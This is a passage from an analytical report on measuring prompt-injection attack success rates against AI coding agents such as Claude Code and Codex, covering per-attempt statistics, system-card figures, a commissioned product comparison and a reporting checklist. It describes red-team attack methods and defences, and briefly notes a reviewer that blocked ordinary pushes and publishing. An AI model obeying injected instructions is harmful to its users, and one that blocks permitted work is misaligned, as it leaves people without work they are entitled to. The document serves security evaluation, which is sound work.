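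The Opus 4.6 result fits the same pattern. If that test also had 14 scenarios, a rate of 78.6% means the attacker broke 11 of them and failed in all 200 attempts on each of the other three. If each attempt succeeded 22.7% of the time in those 11 scenarios and never in the other three, the average success rate per attempt would be 17.8%, and the attacker would have broken almost exactly 78.6% of the scenarios after 200 attempts.

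With *m* scenarios and a separate probability *pᵢ* for each, the expected share broken after *k* attempts is:

(1/*m*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ]

This is never higher than the simple formula applied to the average rate, because further successes in an already broken scenario add nothing. It still assumes that *pᵢ* stays the same across attempts, so both formulas can underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from failures and overestimate that of one who keeps sending near-copies of a failed attack.

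The simple formula doesn't work reliably in reverse either. Applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% after 15 attempts, it gives 1.5% per attempt, about half the reported 3.1%. The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR was about 15 times Opus 5's after one attempt and about ten times after 15.

The right measure depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same hostile email to 10,000 people gets one attempt at each agent, so the success rate per attempt matters most. At a rate of 0.2%, the attacker can expect to compromise about 20 agents. For someone who targets one company and can keep trying, the share of scenarios broken after many attempts is a better measure.

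A study should publish both rates and state whether each attempt repeated the same text, used a new one or responded to earlier failures.

### Reporting ASR and utility together

Suppose a tester gives five hypothetical agents 100 attacks and 100 legitimate tasks.

| Agent | ASR | Utility | Average of utility and attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Cautious | 4% | 82% | 89% |
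| Permissive | 10% | 92% | 91% |
| Badly configured | 12% | 75% | 81.5% |
| Obeys everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Ranking by attack success rate (ASR) puts the useless agent first, while the average in the last column gives it the same score as an agent that obeys every attacker. The average also puts the permissive agent ahead of the cautious one, but if resisting attacks counts double, the cautious agent leads by 91.3% to 90.7%.

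Reporting ASR and utility as a pair lets readers decide how to weigh them. The badly configured agent is worse than the cautious one on both measures, so the cautious one is preferable under any weighting. The choice between the cautious and permissive agents depends on how much harm an attack would do and how much the extra work the permissive one completes is worth.

Besides measuring utility in runs without attacks, it helps to count the attack runs in which the agent both finished the user's task and resisted the attack. If the agent finished the task in 80 of 100 attack runs and the attacker succeeded in 10, the number of runs with both good outcomes could be from 70 to 80.

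Anthropic already reports both refusal and completion rates for a different risk, in which users ask Claude Code for help with hacking. The test runs 61 malicious and 61 permitted prompts ten times each. In the July results, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious prompts and completed 91.6% of the permitted ones, while Opus 5 refused 89.0% and completed 99.8%. The refusal rate alone would not show that Sonnet 5 was less useful on permitted prompts.

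For prompt injection, Anthropic reports how much the protections reduce the ASR but not how many legitimate tasks they disrupt. *SafeClawBench* includes a utility check, but mostly on older models than those in its attack tests, and it states that the check can't support a claim about the trade-off between security and usefulness.

### What the latest system cards report

The most detailed recent figures are for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic reports results for several surfaces, the kinds of environment the agent works in. The protections in the last column are Anthropic's probes, which scan tool results. In the browser test, they also include auto mode's classifier.

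| Test and surface | Attempts | ASR without injection protections | ASR with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark: coding, tools and screens | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | Not reported |
| Shade, older attacker: coding | 200 per scenario | 9.26%, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Shade, stronger attacker: coding | 200 per scenario | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Shade: screens | 200 per scenario | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
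| Anthropic's browser test | 10 per scenario | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The same model has an ASR per attempt of 0.1% in one row and 56.87% in another. Much of the difference comes from the attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the final test, and trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls the resulting threat model "highly permissive" and the test a useful stress test. The zero in the last row is based on 1,100 attempts in total, too few to show that the true rate is zero.

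The models ranked differently against the stronger attacker than against the older one. Without injection protections, Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker (2.68% versus 9.26%) but a higher rate against the stronger one (90.93% versus 56.87%). Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning had the lowest unprotected rate against the stronger attacker, at 19.47%. With the protections on, its rate fell to 15.76%, but Fable 5.1's was lower still at 12.80%.

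### When another model answers

Even "without injection protections", Fable 5.1 still runs behind classifiers meant to prevent misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older model may answer instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8 in these tests. The rates for Fable 5.1 therefore reflect a combination of models.

In the test with the stronger coding attacker, the classifier sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifier didn't pick requests at random and may have sent the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

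paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, writes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. That is true of the two coding tests in the table. But on the Gray Swan benchmark, four of the five successful attacks were on Fable 5.1 itself, as were eight of the 29 in the browser test.

These safeguards also make the model less useful. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, and paddo reports that it scored 5.1 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 lost those points on tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic ran its injection tests only on Fable 5.1, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards raise or lower the ASR overall.

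### Which figures can be compared

Figures are easiest to compare when they come from the same version of a test with the same number of attempts. On the September version of the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. All three had the misuse classifiers on and the injection protections off.

Comparisons between companies need more caution, because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards. On the same version, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. On the July version, the best was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5.

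The choice of attacks also affects the results. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several of the models targeted in its contests, which puts those models at a disadvantage. In September, Anthropic therefore left those models out. In July, it included one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but warned that that model's result wasn't comparable.

Several other comparisons would be misleading:

| Figures | Why they don't match |
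|---|---|
| Opus 5 at 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September | The benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 and 1,804, and another model could answer some requests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% | The first comes from the July version and the second from the September one |
| Opus 5 at 0.56% and 2.68% against Shade's older coding attacker | In the later test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests |
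| Opus 5 on screens "without thinking", at 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September | The July runs had reasoning switched on by mistake |
| Fable 5.1 at 9.26% of attempts and Opus 4.6 at 78.6% after 200 | One is a rate per attempt and the other a rate after many attempts, on different surfaces |

The September card also predates the current models, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new card has its own section on prompt injection, so the Fable 5.1 rates shouldn't be applied to Fable 5.2. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash likewise don't carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

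OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol". The overview gives no rate, number of attempts or surface for this claim, so it supports ranking those two OpenAI models but not comparing either with a Claude or Gemini model.

The Gray Swan figures also compare models rather than installed products. They don't include Codex's sandbox or Claude Code's auto mode, so they can help estimate how often a model will follow planted instructions, but not how often an attack on Codex or Claude Code will cause damage.

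## Judging a published comparison of Claude Code and Codex

Few tests run the same attacks against both Claude Code and Codex with their automatic reviewers on. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran one in July 2026. Anthropic commissioned it and published the results on 7 August, in the announcement that made auto mode Claude Code's default. The results strongly favour Claude Code, so readers need to know how much of the difference is due to the test rather than the products.

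### The design and the results

Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. In some scenarios the agent's tools returned text, and in others the agent operated a browser through screenshots. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test environment, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July.

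| Product and model | Mode | ASR | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code with the same three models | `bypassPermissions` | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The nonzero counts in the last column are the whole numbers that fit the percentages Anthropic published. Claude Code with almost all its protections off had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than Codex with its reviewer on.

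If every attempt was independent, chance can't explain the gap between 0 successes against Claude Code and 42 against Codex. But attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, and the rates don't show how many scenarios the 42 successes came from. With ten attempts per scenario, it could be as few as five. If exactly five scenarios worked against Codex and none against Claude Code, two equally vulnerable products would produce a split that lopsided against Codex once in 32 tests. There is stronger evidence for a gap without defences, because the 137 successes against Codex in Full Access came from at least 14 scenarios, while attacks on the three Claude models in `bypassPermissions` succeeded in at most two scenarios in total.

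### What zero successes can rule out

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*. The limit for auto mode depends on what *n* should be.

| Assumption about the ten attempts at each scenario | Effective sample | Upper limit on the ASR |
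|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 720 | 0.4% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| Always the same result | 72 | 4.1% |

The middle row uses a standard correction for repeated measurements, 720 / (1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts at one scenario. Nobody has published that correlation for this test. In Gray Swan's screen-based test of Opus 5, every success came from a single scenario out of 14, which suggests that the correlation can be high. About 4% is therefore the safer upper limit on the share of other scenarios of this kind that might work against Claude Code. Pooling the three Claude models doesn't lower this limit much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

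A public challenge on an OpenClaw assistant is a more extreme case. Willison reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that people made about 6,000 attempts by email to get the assistant to reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate. But the challenge tested only one assistant, which ran Opus 4.6 under instructions that explicitly forbade revealing credentials in response to an email. As a sample of scenarios, *n* is 1 and the upper limit is 95%. The result is therefore very weak evidence about any other assistant, although it is good evidence about this one.

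### What each automatic mode contributed

Codex's attack success rate fell from 19.03% in Full Access to 5.83% with Auto-review, a relative reduction of about 69%. The 95% range for that reduction is roughly 57% to 78% if the attempts were independent, and 13% to 89% if only the 72 scenarios are treated as independent.

The reduction isn't due to Auto-review alone, because Full Access also removes the sandbox. It is also smaller than expected from OpenAI's own tests. Trębacz and colleagues reported that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases in three attack categories and 90.2% across all categories. If Auto-review had examined the harmful action in each of the 137 successful attacks, there would have been about one success at the first rate and 13 at the second, but Trajectory Labs found 42. Auto-review may have performed worse on these attacks, or many harmful actions may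 never have reached it.

The second explanation is plausible for the browser scenarios. Trajectory Labs supplied the browser through MCP, so the Codex sandbox may not have covered it, and a call that wasn't labelled as destructive may have run without review. Anthropic doesn't say how Trajectory Labs labelled its tools. A count of the actions each reviewer received would show whether this mattered.

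In Claude Code, two of 2,160 attack attempts on the three models succeeded in `bypassPermissions` mode, and none succeeded in auto mode. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to prevent. If it had no effect, each success would have been equally likely in either mode, and both would have occurred in `bypassPermissions` one time in four. The test therefore can't distinguish auto mode from no protection. The unguarded runs mainly show how well the models resisted these attacks on their own, although Anthropic included them to illustrate the value of several layers of defence.

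Measuring auto mode's contribution requires a model against which the attacks often succeed. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, an effect large enough to detect easily. Opus 4.7, which Trajectory Labs used to develop the attacks, was a suitable model, but Anthropic's published results don't include it.

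### Who paid and who published

Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, published it and used it to support a change to its own product. It also disclosed several facts that weaken its case, including the missing browser safeguards and a Codex update that could change the results. The scenarios were kept from Anthropic, so it could not train its models or classifier on them.

Trajectory Labs doesn't appear to have published its own report. Outsiders can't inspect the scenarios or logs, or check whether Trajectory Labs ran configurations that Anthropic left out. Anthropic also doesn't say who chose the reasoning settings or whether it had the right to stop publication.

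METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was more explicit about such limits in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). It states in an opening note that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The note does not remove OpenAI's influence, but readers learn about it before they reach the results.

### Whether the products faced equal conditions

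Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. This could have put Claude at a disadvantage, since an attack that works on one model may also work on related models. It could also have helped Claude, because Anthropic knew Opus 4.7 well and may have trained its successors to resist the kinds of attack that worked on it, even without access to these 72 scenarios. The results don't show which effect was larger.

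The test reused attacks developed elsewhere and didn't tune them to the model each product was running. A more capable or better-informed attacker could succeed much more often. In an earlier OpenAI comparison, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Opus 5 did well in the Trajectory Labs test, but its attack success rate was 90.93% in Anthropic's September coding test, which used an attacker trained on the scenarios and no injection protections. An older Claude model may have answered some of the requests in Anthropic's test.

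GPT-5.6 Sol ran at "max" reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high". Anthropic says it wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest level of reasoning. The higher setting may not have favoured Codex, because more reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on. But for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 0.5% with reasoning and zero without it. Running each model at several levels would have shown whether the difference in effort helped or hurt Codex.

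Both products used the same simple browser tools, which made the comparison cleaner in one respect but left out the safeguards in each maker's Chrome extension. No attacks on Claude Code succeeded in auto mode, so its extension's safeguards couldn't have lowered its rate. But 42 attacks on Codex succeeded, and Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable in the browser scenarios, so Codex's extension might have prevented some of them. Leaving out both sets of safeguards could therefore have made the measured gap wider than the gap between the products people install, but not narrower.

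Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying models. That is sensible for the browser scenarios, but the Codex and Claude Code runs also differed in harness and reasoning effort, so the results don't completely isolate the effect of the models.

**Updates.** The comparison was published three weeks after its version cut-off. In a footnote, Anthropic warns that the Codex figures might be different after an Auto-review update from the previous week. It may mean Codex 0.146.1. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) dates that release to 5 August and describes it as introducing safer Auto-review defaults for models with strong hacking skills. That date doesn't quite fit the footnote, so Anthropic could have meant another release.

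However, Codex kept the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol when ChatGPT received a newer one on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The Full Access result therefore still applied to the model Codex users had when Anthropic published, while the Auto-review result was more likely to be out of date. Codex has had many releases since then, so neither result describes the current product.

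### The missing utility figures

Anthropic doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed in this evaluation. The announcement includes other signs that auto mode is practical. Team and Enterprise customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests, though this compares people who chose auto mode with people who didn't. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contain a blocked action, but this figure doesn't show whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

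This omission matters because two products with similar attack success rates can differ greatly in usefulness, as an outside test of both products shows. On the 30 ordinary injections in RedClaw-Bench, Li and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks differed by only two between Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. But Codex completed 21 of the 30 legitimate tasks (70.0%), while Claude Code completed 11 (36.7%). These are older models, and the settings are unclear, so the figures can't fill the gap in Anthropic's results.

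Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, has also raised false alarms. Vaughan (2026) reports that version 0.144.0, released on 9 July, gave Auto-review a stricter prompt that made it block ordinary work, treating normal pushes to private repositories as data theft and routine package publishing as a supply-chain attack. OpenAI withdrew the change. A test of that version might have recorded a lower ASR for Codex, which would have looked like better security without a utility figure.

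Even a small set of harmless tasks helps, provided that readers allow for the imprecision of its result. *CodeIPI*, an open, versioned test from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), combines 35 injected samples with ten harmless ones and reports no false positives for any model. By the formula above, zero errors on ten distinct samples is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%.

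### Replies and later tests

The day after publication, Willison wrote that he would like more independent confirmation. Nobody has published an independent rerun of the 72 scenarios since, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the comparison.

OpenAI had published its own injection results four days earlier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with hostile external content, and slightly lower rates for the smaller Terra and Luna models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its latest model scored over 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks. Each company's model therefore looks robust in that company's own tests, and the rate depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of product.

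PromptArmor (the security company, not the defence of the same name) later tested many models on attacks hidden in business tasks. It sells security services but makes neither Claude Code nor Codex, and it ran every model at the same medium effort. The table compares its *FrontierBreach* results with the earlier ones.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, product defences off | 19.03% | 0.09%, average of three models |
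| Gray Swan benchmark, July version, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 2.0%, Opus 5 |
| FrontierBreach | 33.3% (±6.7 points) | 10.0% (±4.2 points), Opus 5 |
| OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | 3.77% | Not tested |

Claude was more resistant in all three tests that included both makers' models, so it is unlikely that Trajectory Labs' choices created the whole gap. The size of the gap is much less certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 200 times Claude's in the first row, ten times in the second and three times in the third. Schneier on Security reproduced the Gray Swan figures from Anthropic's system card, so FrontierBreach is the only one of the three tests whose results neither maker published.

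The ranking may not hold for newer models. On FrontierBreach, GPT-6 Astra had an attack success rate of 7.6% (±3.8 points) and Claude Fable 5.2 had 10.0% (±4.2 points), a difference smaller than either margin. Someone choosing between the products in December 2026 can't rely on the August result even for the models' relative resistance. FrontierBreach doesn't test Claude Code's auto mode or Codex's Auto-review, so its results can't be used to update that part of the comparison.

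### What later attacks imply

Outside researchers have since demonstrated attacks on the automatic modes of both Claude Code (Willison, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026) and Codex (veganmosfet, blog post, 2026).

These demonstrations don't contradict the result of 0 in 720. The upper limits of 0.4% and 4% apply to attacks like those in the test set, and an attacker can use a different kind. Repeating the same 72 scenarios a thousand times each would not reveal whether such an attack works. In Gray Swan's public contest, people similarly kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate for three weeks. A fixed test set contains only attacks its designers had thought of by a certain date, so it needs new scenarios from people outside the project, as well as adaptive attacks, to stay informative.

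A demonstration proves that an attack is possible in one configuration, but it doesn't show how often attackers would succeed across many tasks. Counting the demonstrations against each product therefore can't rank the products either.

### A reporting checklist

A comparison that includes everything in the left column has enough information for readers to check it and for another laboratory to attempt a rerun. The right column gives a case where the information was missing or where omitting it would have misled readers.

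| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the product, model and reviewer, with the dates of the runs | OpenAI changed Auto-review between the Trajectory Labs test and its publication |
| Permission mode, sandbox, network policy and how approval requests were answered | Li and colleagues reported only "official default settings", which could mean several configurations |
| Reasoning effort for each model | Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" and Claude at "high" |
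| Which model answered each request | Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests in one coding test of Fable 5.1 |
| Evidence that the agent read each attack | The benchmark that Shaw audited had silently dropped 39 of its 43 attacks |
| The exact condition for success, checked against what the agent did | Counting any use of a suspicious tool gave an ASR of 21.7%, and checking the details of each call gave 1.2% |
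| Successes per attempt and per scenario | The 42 successes against Codex could have come from five scenarios or from 42 |
| Raw counts for every percentage | Without them, readers can't calculate a confidence interval for Anthropic's Apollo exercise or OpenAI's recall tests |
| Results with the defences off, on a model that the attacks can beat | Auto mode had only two successful attacks to prevent in 2,160 attempts |
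| Legitimate tasks completed and harmless actions blocked | SafeClawArena measured neither, so SeClaw's lower ASR may have come at a high cost in utility |
| Which model and harness the tester used to develop the attacks | DTap tuned its attacks on OpenAI's toolkit, then compared that toolkit with OpenClaw |
| Full results of every repeat run | Shan and colleagues added newly blocked attacks to the defence rate but never subtracted newly successful ones |
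| Who paid, who chose the settings and who could veto publication | Anthropic disclosed that it commissioned the test but not the other two |
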